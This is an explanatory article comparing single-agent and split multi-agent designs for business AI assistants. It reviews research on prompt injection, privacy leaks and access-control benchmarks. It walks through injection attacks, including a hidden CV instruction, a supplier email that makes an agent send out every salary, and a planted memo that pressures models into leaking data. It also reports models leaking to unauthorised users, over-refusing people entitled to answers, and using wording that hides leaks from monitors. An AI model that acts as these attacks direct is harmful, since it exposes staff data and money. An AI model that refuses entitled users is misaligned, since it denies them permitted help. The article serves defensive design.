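# Splitting capabilities across separate AI agents or trusting one model's judgment

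## What are the two designs, and what does each ask you to trust?

An AI agent is a language model together with the text it works from, the tools it can call and the program that runs it. The program sends the model text, and the model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that searches an inbox or makes a bank transfer. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the model has finished. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools distinguish an agent from a chatbot that only talks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) described agents as systems that can act autonomously with real-world effects and may be open to hijacking.

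Many agents deal with more than one audience, meaning a person or group with its own limits on what it may know and ask for. A company's staff and its customers, for example, are separate audiences. Whoever deploys the agent has to keep the audiences apart, and there are two basic ways to do it. In a single-agent design, one agent holds all the data and tools and serves everyone. It relies on contextual judgment, which is the model's decision about what to do or disclose, given who is asking and why. In a split design, the deployer divides the data, tools or audiences among several agents, and code outside the models enforces the division. A deployer can also combine the two designs.

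### One stream of text

A model's context window contains everything the model can refer to while it writes, and Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. It includes the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), every message so far, the results of tool calls, any documents, the descriptions of the tools and the model's own output. Current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, can hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words). A small firm could give one model much of its paperwork at once, although Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

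The model receives all of this as a single sequence. Developers add tags to mark which text came from the system prompt, the user or a tool. They train the model to give the system prompt priority over the user and to treat a web page fetched by a tool as information, never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers to identify, from a model's internal states, which source the model attributed a passage to. The attribution depended more on how the passage sounded than on its tag, so text in a web page that sounds like a user registers as the user's.

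That weakness makes prompt injection possible. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. Without any access to the system, a candidate can hide text in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview.

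Older technologies solved a similar problem by separating commands from data. Whistling into a telephone could affect the network until control commands moved to a different channel from voices, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. Databases had SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command, and programmers now prevent it with queries that keep the two apart. A language model has no such separation. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never go away completely, and advises designers to limit what a fooled model can do.

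### A firm of 40 people, drawn twice

Suppose a firm of 40 people has an AI assistant. Staff ask it about their payslips, customers ask where their orders are, and suppliers ask when the firm will pay their invoices. The assistant has access to payroll, the customer records, the firm's inbox and a payment tool so that it can answer these people and act on what they say.

In the single-agent design, one model has one context window and four connections. The system prompt describes the three audiences and what each may have. The model reads suppliers' emails in the same context window from which it can open payroll or send money. If a supplier asks what the finance director earns, only the model's judgment prevents it from answering.

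Drawn as a split design, the same firm might have four agents.

| Agent | Deals with | Can read | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff agent | The employee who has logged in | That employee's own payroll record | Answer questions |
| Customer agent | The customer who has logged in | That customer's own record | Answer questions |
| Mail agent | Suppliers and anyone else who writes in | The inbox | Draft replies, fill in a payment form |
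| Payment agent | Nobody outside the firm | Completed payment forms | Pay suppliers on an approved list |

A short program sits between the mail agent and the payment agent. It accepts a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, checks them against the firm's own list and discards anything else. Even if a hostile email takes over the mail agent entirely, it can't expose anyone's salary, because the mail agent has no way to open payroll. The email could still cause a wrong amount to be entered on the form.

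The split can also keep an agent from answering a question when other agents hold the information. Suppose an employee asks why a customer's refund has not gone out. The answer lies partly in the customer's record, partly in the inbox and partly with the payment agent. A single agent could look up all of this information, but the staff agent has access to none of it.

The table divides data, tools and audiences together, but a designer can divide any of them alone. Dividing the data limits what each agent can disclose, and dividing the tools limits what it can do. Giving each audience its own agent keeps conversations apart, but this helps little if every agent can open the whole payroll. A designer can also run the agents on models from different developers. A trick that works on one model may not work on another, but if both have the same access to payroll, either can leak the same salary.

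Tool permissions also control less than they seem to. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they determine whether an agent may call a tool, but not which facts it may put into the call. An agent may need a customer's occupation to route a support request, but have no reason to send it to a marketing service. Models often fail to make this distinction. In 40 of 90 test sessions, they passed on details that a written policy required them to withhold, after a planted memo claimed the details were necessary. Dividing data therefore requires rules about where each fact may go as well as who may see it.

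### The security case for splitting

The reasoning behind the split design dates to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for computers that serve several people with different authority. In one of its examples, an airline's reservation clerks can make and cancel bookings, and its boarding clerks can also print the passenger list. The airline might keep that list from reservation clerks so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. The firm of 40 has much the same problem with its payroll.

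The most relevant principle here is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it was to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs someone has to examine after a misuse. The argument applies even to programs that are neither malicious nor especially unreliable. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that no one yet knew how to build a system without flaws, and they offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

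A program can also do harm while working as intended. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, collected statistics on its own use. To let it save them, the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the billing records. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

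Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to specify which it was using. The engineers' code was correct until they added the permission. Hardy proposed that users give the compiler an unforgeable ticket, called a capability, instead of a file name. The ticket both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, so a user with no right to write to the billing file has no ticket for it.

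The single agent is in the same position as the compiler. A supplier has no authority to move the firm's money but can write to the agent, which does. An assistant that was harmless when it only summarised email becomes dangerous once someone connects the payment tool, even though the model hasn't changed. David C also compares the model to Hardy's compiler, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody knows how to repair it the way Hardy could repair the compiler. He repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the firm would let a stranger do.

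OpenSSH, which lets users log in to a computer remotely, is a practical example. The process handling each connection used to have full control of the machine, so a bug in the code that read network data could give an outsider that control. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the program in two. One process handles all the network traffic and has no privileges or access to files until the user has logged in. A small monitor keeps the privileges. When the network process needs a signature made with the server's secret key, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor checks that the request is valid at that stage of the login and returns the signature. The key never leaves the monitor, which shuts down if it receives an invalid request.

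After the change, about two thirds of the code ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues estimated from this that two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra power, but they called the estimate back-of-the-envelope because it assumes that bugs are spread evenly. Their review of known security holes is better evidence. The split contained the ones they examined, including one in an outside compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. They changed only about 2% of the existing lines and added some three thousand new ones. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds, barely longer than the 0.767 seconds it took before.

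An intruder who has taken over the network process will next attack the monitor through the requests it accepts, so Provos and colleagues stress careful auditing of that interface. It is a trust boundary, a point where information or requests pass between parts of a system with different permissions. In OpenSSH the boundary is narrow because requests come in a few fixed types and ordinary code checks each one. The analogy with agents is weakest here, because agents usually send each other sentences. A sentence from a fooled agent can carry the attacker's instruction to the next one, so the program between the firm's mail agent and payment agent accepts three fields and no prose.

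In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply Saltzer and Schroeder's list of security principles to agents. They propose a long-lived agent that keeps the user's profile and has no contact with outside parties, and short-lived agents that deal with outside services, each with only the data its task needs.

### Several agents without a split

A system can have several agents without splitting capabilities between them. Anthropic's guide to context engineering recommends sub-agents, which share a task but have their own context windows, to keep the lead agent's window uncluttered. Each sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens, then return a summary of one or two thousand. This purpose is unrelated to security, and all the agents could be using the same passwords.

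Suppose the firm's four agents share a file of notes and a single login. A supplier's email persuades the mail agent to save a note saying that this supplier's invoices need no checking. The payment agent loads the note the next morning, with nothing to indicate that it is wrong. The same email could also lead the mail agent to request a salary from the payroll database, which would return it because the request came through the shared login. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism applies to the notes, because every mechanism that users share, especially shared variables, is a potential path for information between them. Hardy's story applies to the login, because the database can't identify which agent is asking, just as the operating system couldn't identify whose authority the compiler was using. OpenSSH's designers gave the network process its own user ID, so the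 operating system kept it away from other processes. The firm could similarly give each agent a separate login, have the database enforce the limits, and ensure that no agent relies on memory that another can write.

### The privacy case for judgment

Splitting stops information from flowing unless a job requires it. By contrast, Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, discussed in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. For example, people do not ask their coworkers what they earn, but reporting their own earnings to the tax authority does not violate their privacy.

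Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information travels. Nissenbaum insists on all five because a description that leaves one out is ambiguous. Suppose someone asks the firm's assistant what Dana, an employee, earns. The subject is Dana, the type of information is salary, and the sender is the firm, acting through its assistant. Whether the assistant may share the figure depends on the recipient and the transmission principle. It may tell Dana but not a colleague. It may tell a mortgage lender only with Dana's consent, but it may tell the tax authority without her consent because the law requires it.

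Even five parameters may be too few. Dana's manager may need the figure for a pay review but should not use it in a leaving speech, and it is hard to express that difference without mentioning what the information is for. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as another parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. A permission list that lets managers open payroll specifies only the recipient and the type of information. A model that can read the request, the calendar and the previous messages might do better.

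*Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that when an agent searches for documents as it works, nobody can list in advance which ones it will access, so a rule-writer cannot review them one by one.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends the five parameters from disclosures to actions. The sender is now whoever originated the request, and the transmission principle is the authority under which the agent acts. On this view, a prompt injection falsifies one of the parameters. For example, text disguised as a system message falsifies the sender, and an email claiming that the finance director has already approved a payment falsifies the authority. A model that weighs context can therefore go wrong whenever someone else can write part of that context.

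However, contextual integrity does not show that the single agent is the better design. Nissenbaum allows designers to fix some parameters in advance when the setting limits who the actors are and what information is involved, as in a hospital. The firm's staff agent does this by fixing both the recipient and the subject as the logged-in employee, which leaves far less for the model to judge.

### What each design trusts

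The single-agent design trusts the model to read the situation correctly. In every conversation, the model has to work out who is asking, about whom, for what purpose and on what authority, from text that the person asking may have written. Firms do trust people in this way. An office manager in a company of 40 may well see the payroll, the inbox and the bank account, and Saltzer and Schroeder granted that in some settings a code of ethics protects information well enough without help from the computer. But a model receives everything as a single stream of text, and Ye and colleagues found that models can mistake text from someone else for their own thoughts, which an office manager reading a supplier's letter does not do.

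With the split design, you trust boundaries that someone drew in advance. The boundaries have to match the flows the firm needs, the code has to enforce them, and whatever crosses them has to be harmless. The models inside still exercise judgment, but over fewer things.

The two designs also tend to fail differently. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended granting access only by explicit permission, because a mistake in such a scheme usually causes a refusal, which people notice quickly. If a system instead allows everything except what is on a list, a mistake usually allows access that should have been blocked, and this can go unnoticed in normal use. A split design grants access explicitly, so an employee who cannot get an answer about a refund will complain. A single agent that can open everything has to judge what to withhold. It may refuse someone entitled to help, but its disclosures to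 the wrong person are harder to notice because they look like any other answer.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy solves the problem, because a rule strict enough to stop every false claim will block some true ones, and a looser rule will let through an attacker who supplies the right story. Suppose a supplier emails to say that its bank details have changed and that the finance director agreed to the new account by phone this morning. The firm should pay into the new account if this is true, but would be sending money to a thief if it is false, and the email reads the same either way. The single agent has to guess, while the split design as described refuses, which is wrong whenever the supplier is honest. However, the argument depends on the agent having no evidence beyond what is in front of it, and a firm can get more by calling the finance director. Saltzer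 and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, under which a lock needs two keys held by different people, leads to the same advice. The payment program can require the director's own confirmation before it accepts a new account, whatever the email claims.

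## How well does one model keep different audiences apart?

The single-agent design relies on the model to judge what is appropriate to share in each context, and researchers first tested this judgment on simple cases. ConfAIde, a test from 2024, had models rate how sensitive a piece of information was, decide whether to share it among several people, and write up meetings. GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time, according to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025). PrivacyLens, also from 2024, extended the test to agents by using simulated sequences of tool calls. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026) reports that in both tests, models' behavior didn't match their answers to questions about privacy. For example, a model might correctly answer that a fact was private, then include it in an email.

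Early tests like these usually had one secret and one recipient. The firm's assistant deals with dozens of people who are entitled to different information.

### A secret and a list of names

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Muses-Bench, the most direct test of this situation. The paper was first posted in April 2026, and its current version covers 26 models.

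The paper describes a shared assistant as a decision problem. Each user *i* has a level of authority, some private information and a utility function *Uᵢ*, which measures how well an action *a* serves that user. The agent should choose the action that maximises the weighted sum *w₁U₁(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)*, but only from a set *F* of permitted actions. Two hard rules define *F*. The agent may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone senior, and it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorises. For example, showing the payroll to a supplier is outside *F*, so the agent may not do it however much the supplier would gain.

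The benchmark fixes the weights and the policy in advance, so it tests whether a model follows a given rule about who may know what. Following a stated rule is easier than working out a sensible one from the situation.

The access-control task has 216 scenarios. In each, the system prompt describes a restricted resource, such as a salary database, and lists the people authorised to see it. The prompt instructs the model to give those people the full contents, refuse everyone else and always verify who is asking. The restricted information is in the model's context throughout. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the users for up to ten rounds of conversation. An HR director might ask for total salary spending while an engineer asks about possible pay cuts.

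Yang and colleagues ran the scenarios under four conditions: no attack, false claims of authorisation, pressure or urgency, and role-playing. In the firm, a colleague asking for Dana's salary might add that the finance director has already approved it, or that payroll closes in ten minutes. They also tested three ways of marking who was speaking. Neither this nor the type of attack made much difference compared with the choice of model.

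Two scores measure the results. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users to whom the model neither revealed a secret detail, such as a password, nor announced that they had access. The utility score is the share of authorised users who received the required content, so a polite but vague answer counts as a failure. A model that refused everyone would score 100 for privacy and 0 for utility.

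| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

Both GPT models had almost perfect privacy scores, but GPT-5.6-Sol withheld answers from about four in ten users who were entitled to them, a failure called over-refusal. In the firm, an assistant like this would often refuse the payroll manager's requests for payroll data. A model can score well on privacy because it is reluctant to tell anyone anything, even if it is bad at telling people apart.

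Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, served nearly every authorised user but leaked to at least one unauthorised person in 36% of conversations. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on both scores, so a model can withhold information from unauthorised users without failing many authorised ones. Even so, a score of 98.1 means about one unauthorised user in fifty got information they should not have, which is a lot for payroll data. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests.

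Most models protected private information less well as conversations got longer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 after the first round to 91.1 after the tenth. Yang and colleagues also compared the first and last replies in the same conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell from 98.6 to 77.8 while its utility score rose from 94.7 to 96.7, as it became more likely to answer everyone. GPT-5.2's privacy score stayed at 100 throughout. A single question is therefore a poor test of an assistant that staff will use all day.

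A model can refuse access to a restricted resource and still reveal the information in it. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised user access to a password vault. After the user supplied a pretext, it revealed a valuable session ID from the vault while still insisting that direct access was prohibited.

Models can also wrongly assume that a senior job title carries more authority. In a related task on conflicting instructions, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the models to ignore titles. Three of the four models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. In the firm, a junior payroll clerk may be allowed to see salaries that the head of sales is not, so an assistant that defers to seniority would get their access wrong.

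### Separate conversations, same knowledge

Yang and colleagues reran the access-control scenarios on four models with only one user speaking, to test whether models do better when they don't have to deal with several people at once. They kept the system prompt, the scripted attacks, the simulated user and the ten-round limit the same.

| Model | Privacy: group → alone | Utility: group → alone |
|---|---|---|
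| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 → 89.6 | 97.4 → 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 → 68.1 | 60.3 → 99.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2 → 94.0 | 55.1 → 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.9 → 88.5 | 89.6 → 98.8 |

(The group scores differ slightly from the main results because this comparison uses matched scenarios and counts only the secret details themselves.)

All four models served authorised users better alone than in a group. Yang and colleagues infer that attackers in a group make models refuse legitimate requests too. But privacy improved only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three leaked more when alone with an attacker, and GPT-5.2 went from no leaks to leaking in 32% of conversations. They suggest that the presence of legitimate users in a group helps the model follow the policy.

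Most of the large change in GPT-5.2's results came from a greater willingness to answer. It stopped refusing many people it should have helped, but it began helping many it should have refused. If a leak and a wrongful refusal count equally, the average of its two scores rose only from 80 to 84. By the same measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 88 to 95, which is a real improvement in telling people apart.

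This control separates the conversations, but the agent still holds the secret, so it does not test the split design. It corresponds to giving staff, customers and suppliers their own chat windows with an agent that can open the whole payroll. That arrangement would have improved privacy with one of these models and worsened it with the other three. By contrast, a staff agent that can open only the logged-in employee's record has nobody else's salary to reveal.

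A model's replies can reveal a secret in its context window even when they never mention it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested whether an adversary could tell from a model's replies which memories about a user the model had in context. In some cases, the adversary did better than chance at detecting a memory that the reply did not discuss.

Ruzzetti and colleagues found the reverse, that models leaked more often when a group would see the answer. Their MuPPET test has 562 conversations within teams of 20 coworkers. The model speaks for one team member and has notes from that person's earlier conversations, which mix useful preferences with sensitive facts. A colleague then asks an ordinary work question. GPT-5.5 leaked sensitive facts in 14.2% of cases when only that colleague would see the answer and in 26.7% when the whole group would. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so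 in 9.9% and 23.5% of cases, respectively.

The two results are compatible because the benchmarks handle groups differently. In Muses-Bench, the model can answer the HR director and refuse the engineer in separate replies. In MuPPET, everyone reads the same reply, so each fact in it has to be suitable for every reader. With three private facts and 19 colleagues, the model has 57 pairs of fact and person to get right. MuPPET's colleagues also aren't attacking the assistant, so their messages contain fewer warning signs.

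In those comparisons, the model had a note on what its user wanted kept private. Without the note, GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 49% of the group conversations. The strictest privacy instruction reduced this to 9.3%, but the share of useful answers fell from 82% to 66%.

Ruzzetti and colleagues then asked the models simpler questions about the same conversations, such as who was taking part and who already knew the sensitive fact. The Llama models often lost track of the people. Most of the frontier models' leaks happened either because the model misjudged what was suitable for the group as a whole, or even though it answered all the simpler questions correctly. Explaining the rules again may not prevent the second kind of leak, because the model can already answer correctly but doesn't act on those answers.

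### What a long memory adds

An assistant that remembers past conversations has more information to disclose and more occasions to do so. CIMemories (Mireshghallah et al.) tested this with ten invented people, each with an average of 147 personal facts and 45 tasks, such as applying for a loan. A fact could be necessary to share for one task and inappropriate for another. GPT-5 labelled each pair of fact and task under three different attitudes to privacy, and the test used only the pairs on which all three agreed, so the cases were fairly clear.

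When GPT-5 did one task for each person, it disclosed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately. The figure rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the model did each task five times. The measure counts a fact as leaked if the model ever reveals it where it should not. If a fact has probability *p* of leaking each time, the chance of at least one leak in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 5% chance per message becomes 23% after five messages. An error rate that seems tolerable for one email can therefore be unacceptable for an assistant that writes thousands.

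Models usually identified the right subject but not the right details. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed and 14% of those it did not need. Prompts that stressed privacy made models share everything or nothing. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, at 14.8%, but supplied only 44% of the necessary facts.

*GateMem* (2026) is closer to the firm's situation, because many people add to and query one shared memory. It has 91 long episodes set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with about 13 people in each. The model is told who is asking and what the policy is. With the full history in its context window, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 90% of legitimate requests in the office episodes, but broke the access rules in 34% of the cases that tested them. In the hospital episodes, it correctly answered 91% and broke the rules in 10%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better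 in the office episodes, where it also correctly answered 90% but broke the rules in only 19%.

Many of the hospital failures came from indirect questions, according to a breakdown using the weaker GPT-4o-mini. In one example, a patient's relative asked whether a chart was the dermatology one or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. One memory system labeled its answer as redacted but still confirmed which chart it was.

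*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) studied agents that several people share in a 3D virtual world. Access to everyone's profile helped the model work out which person a conversation was about, but also made it more likely to use information that nobody had revealed in the conversation.

### Disclosure through a tool call

Everything so far concerns what the model writes to people. An agent also discloses information in its tool calls, whose contents the user may never see. Dong and colleagues designed their August 2026 planted-memo experiment around this risk.

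The model's task was to prepare a product offer for an invented customer. It could see the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but the policy barred all four from the tool call. The memo claimed the call required them. Dong and colleagues varied the pressure over six levels. At the lowest, the only pressure was a form with empty slots for the details. At the highest, a supposed compliance lead overrode the policy. Dong and colleagues also varied the policy over four levels and ran each of the 24 combinations once on each of five models, for 120 sessions.

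| What the policy told the model | Sessions that leaked |
|---|---|
| No visible rule | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 |
| The same, and this rule overrides any memo | 8 of 30 |

Clearer rules helped some models more than others. Under the strictest policy, neither DeepSeek model leaked, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. When a model leaked, it sent an average of 3.25 of the four details.

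The models' wording was a poor guide to what they had done. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without ever using the language Dong and colleagues searched for as a sign of making an exception, so a monitor checking only the replies for such language would have missed all 26.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether a forbidden fact could influence the call without appearing in it. When they varied the customer's income across 60 calls to the DeepSeek models, the product tier never changed. The failure they found was plain copying, which is easier to detect than hidden influence.

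The experiment used one invented task, with a single session for each combination, so it can't rank the models reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest leak rate, at 5 of 24 sessions, but only 14 of its replies contained a tool call that the software could read, and the rate among those was 36%. No data left the test system, because Dong and colleagues captured the calls before they could run.

### Training on one user at a time

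Yang and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to training. The standard chat format has one role for all users, so when several people speak, a developer typically writes their names inside a single user message. During fine-tuning, the model learns to produce one good reply to that combined text.

Training on human preferences has a similar limitation because it typically reduces people's judgments of each reply to a single number. A reply that reveals Dana's salary might be just what the HR director wants but a serious breach from Dana's point of view, and one number cannot represent both judgments.

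A second control supports part of this explanation. In Muses-Bench's meeting task, the model must find a time that suits everyone. The four models tested succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often when a single organiser gave the same constraints on behalf of all the participants. Keeping track of separate people is evidently hard for them. This does not prove that training caused the difficulty, since Yang and colleagues did not train a model on multi-user conversations and compare the results. GLM-5.3 also scored well on both access-control measures in the same single-user format, so the format alone does not prevent good performance.

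Training for helpfulness may add to the problem. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be helpful can start volunteering remembered details where they do not belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

Developers try to correct such behaviour by training models further on the instruction hierarchy, which sets whose instructions take priority when those from the system prompt, the user and tools conflict. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. Its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

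This training can also produce over-refusal, because a model can avoid many violations by refusing whenever instructions might conflict. Guo and colleagues therefore treat refusing too much as a shortcut that the training has to prevent. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) found that training on varied artificial conflicts improved behaviour on realistic ones. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested conflicts between the system prompt and the user separately from conflicts between the user and a tool, and found that results still differ between models and types of conflict.

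An instruction hierarchy ranks sources of text, but the firm needs to distinguish between people. Its HR director and its engineer are both users, so the hierarchy gives them equal standing. The deployer can list their different rights in the system prompt, and hierarchy training should make the model more likely to respect that list. The model still has to apply the list to each fact and each reader. Some developers also publish documents on how they want their models to behave. These can describe good judgment in a case like this, but the model has to learn that judgment in training.

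### The case for judgment

These failures do not by themselves show that fixed rules would do better. Many workplace norms are too specific for a list of permissions to capture. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 office tasks in which an agent retrieves eight related pieces of information and sends a message. The recipient needs four of them and should not have the other four. In a negotiation, for example, the other side needs to see the firm's offer but not its walk-away price. Both may be in the same file, so file permissions do not separate them.

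The models Fu and colleagues tested, most of them from 2025 or earlier, were not good at this either. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed something sensitive in 16% of tasks, the lowest rate, and Grok-3 in 51%, the highest. But DeepSeek-R1 conveyed only 53% of what recipients needed, while GPT-5 conveyed 93% and disclosed something sensitive in 28% of tasks. Models also shared information more freely with superiors than with subordinates. They seemed to have a rough sense of organisational hierarchy, but often misjudged whether a particular person should have a given fact.

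A fixed rule can be reliable and still block too much. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes that an assistant should recall a fact only if everyone now present was in the audience when it first recorded that fact. Code applies the rule before any facts reach the model, so no forbidden fact got through in 79 invented scenarios.

Suppose Dana and her manager separately tell the assistant that Dana is moving to the Leeds office. When they later talk to it together, the rule keeps the fact out of the conversation, because neither was present when the other mentioned it. Liu accepts this overblocking because avoiding it would mean inferring what people know from the content of their conversations, which would bring back the risk of a leak.

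Some sensitive facts emerge only when individually harmless records are combined, so nobody can label them in advance. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. Later, a public directory shows that the code refers to a counselling programme. Together, these records reveal that the user is attending counselling on that date.

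MemJoin is a set of 288 cases of this kind, in which a small open model was given ordinary tasks that did not require the sensitive fact. With six different memory systems, the model repeatedly disclosed the full connection in 6% to 14% of cases. When it had the whole history, it did so in 23%. A rule that checks each record separately would allow all of these disclosures. A good enough model could recognize the connection and withhold it. Splitting the data would also prevent the disclosure, but only if the records happened to end up with different agents.

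GateMem has the most useful evidence on what a model loses when it sees less of the history. One of its systems retrieves a few past messages and takes account of who is asking and what the policy allows. In the hospital episodes, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 37% of legitimate requests with this system, compared with 91% when it had the full history. In one example, the system refused to show a pharmacist the patient's current medication list. GPT-5.4 still broke the access rules in 11% of the hospital tests with this system, compared with 10% with the full history.

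Retrieving only part of the history caused roughly half of the lost usefulness, since ordinary retrieval without the policy step scored 65%. That version broke the access rules in 25% of tests, so the policy information did improve privacy. In the office episodes, the policy-aware system was better on balance, reducing violations from 34% to 20% while correct answers fell from 90% to 76%. These results show that a model sometimes needs to see more to know what to withhold, as well as what to answer. They don't show how a strict split would perform, because these systems still left the final decision to the model.

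The advantage of judgment is clearest when nobody foresaw the request. Suppose Dana collapses at work and a colleague asks the assistant for her emergency contact. The staff agent in the split design can open only the colleague's own record, so it cannot help. A single agent could find the phone number and share nothing else from Dana's file. But it might also give the number to someone who made up the emergency, unless it called the contact itself or asked a manager to do so.

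## How often does injected text take over a single agent, and what does it then reach?

In most of the tests so far, a person who wanted a secret had to ask the assistant for it, but an attacker using prompt injection doesn't have to talk to the assistant. A supplier who wants the firm's payroll can hide instructions in an email, which the assistant may read when an employee asks about unpaid invoices.

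The risk depends on how likely the injected text is to take over the agent and how much harm follows if it does. Suppose a hostile email has a 0.2% chance of success, and a success costs the firm £100,000. Each email costs £200 on average. Training a model to resist injected instructions reduces the chance, while limiting its data and tools reduces the harm. Halving either halves the average loss, but a small firm might survive a hundred losses of £1,000 and still go bankrupt after one of £100,000. Model developers can measure only the chance, because the harm depends on which data and tools each customer connects.

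### From one email to the whole payroll

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls it the "lethal trifecta" when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The firm's single agent has all three, because it can open payroll, read email from strangers and reply.

Suppose a supplier's email contains a genuine invoice and, below it, a paragraph telling the assistant to send back everyone's salary. An employee asks which invoices are due this week. The model requests the unread emails, and the program adds their text to the context window, alongside the employee's question. If the model treats the supplier's paragraph as an instruction, it requests the salaries from the payroll tool. The program confirms that the agent may open payroll and returns all 40 salaries. The model writes a reply to the supplier containing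 them, and the program sends it. The model then gives the employee a correct list of the invoices due.

The agent had permission for every call it made, just as Hardy's compiler had permission to write to the billing file. Removing any one of the abilities would have stopped the theft. Without payroll access, the agent would have had no salaries to send, although it could still have forwarded other suppliers' emails. If it hadn't been able to read outsiders' mail, it would not have received the instruction. If it hadn't been able to write to outsiders, the salaries would have stayed in its context window. That last ability is harder to remove than it looks, because a payment reference or web address can also carry data out.

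In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let injected text extract data without the user doing anything.

The trifecta tests whether an agent can be used to steal data, so an agent can pass it and still be dangerous. If hidden text causes the firm's assistant to pay a false invoice, the attacker needs no private data and no reply. Removing the assistant's payroll access but leaving its payment tool would break the trifecta without removing the most expensive risk.

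### How often current models give in

According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its model GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means that about one indirect injection in 35 got through. In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions that rank higher, such as the system prompt. In an indirect injection, such as the supplier's email, the instructions arrive in material that a tool returns.

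Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against it. These are success rates in OpenAI's test environments and don't measure how likely a real deployment is to be breached.

Anthropic tests its models on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. In September 2026, the company described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on this benchmark. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, explains the test and gives detailed results.

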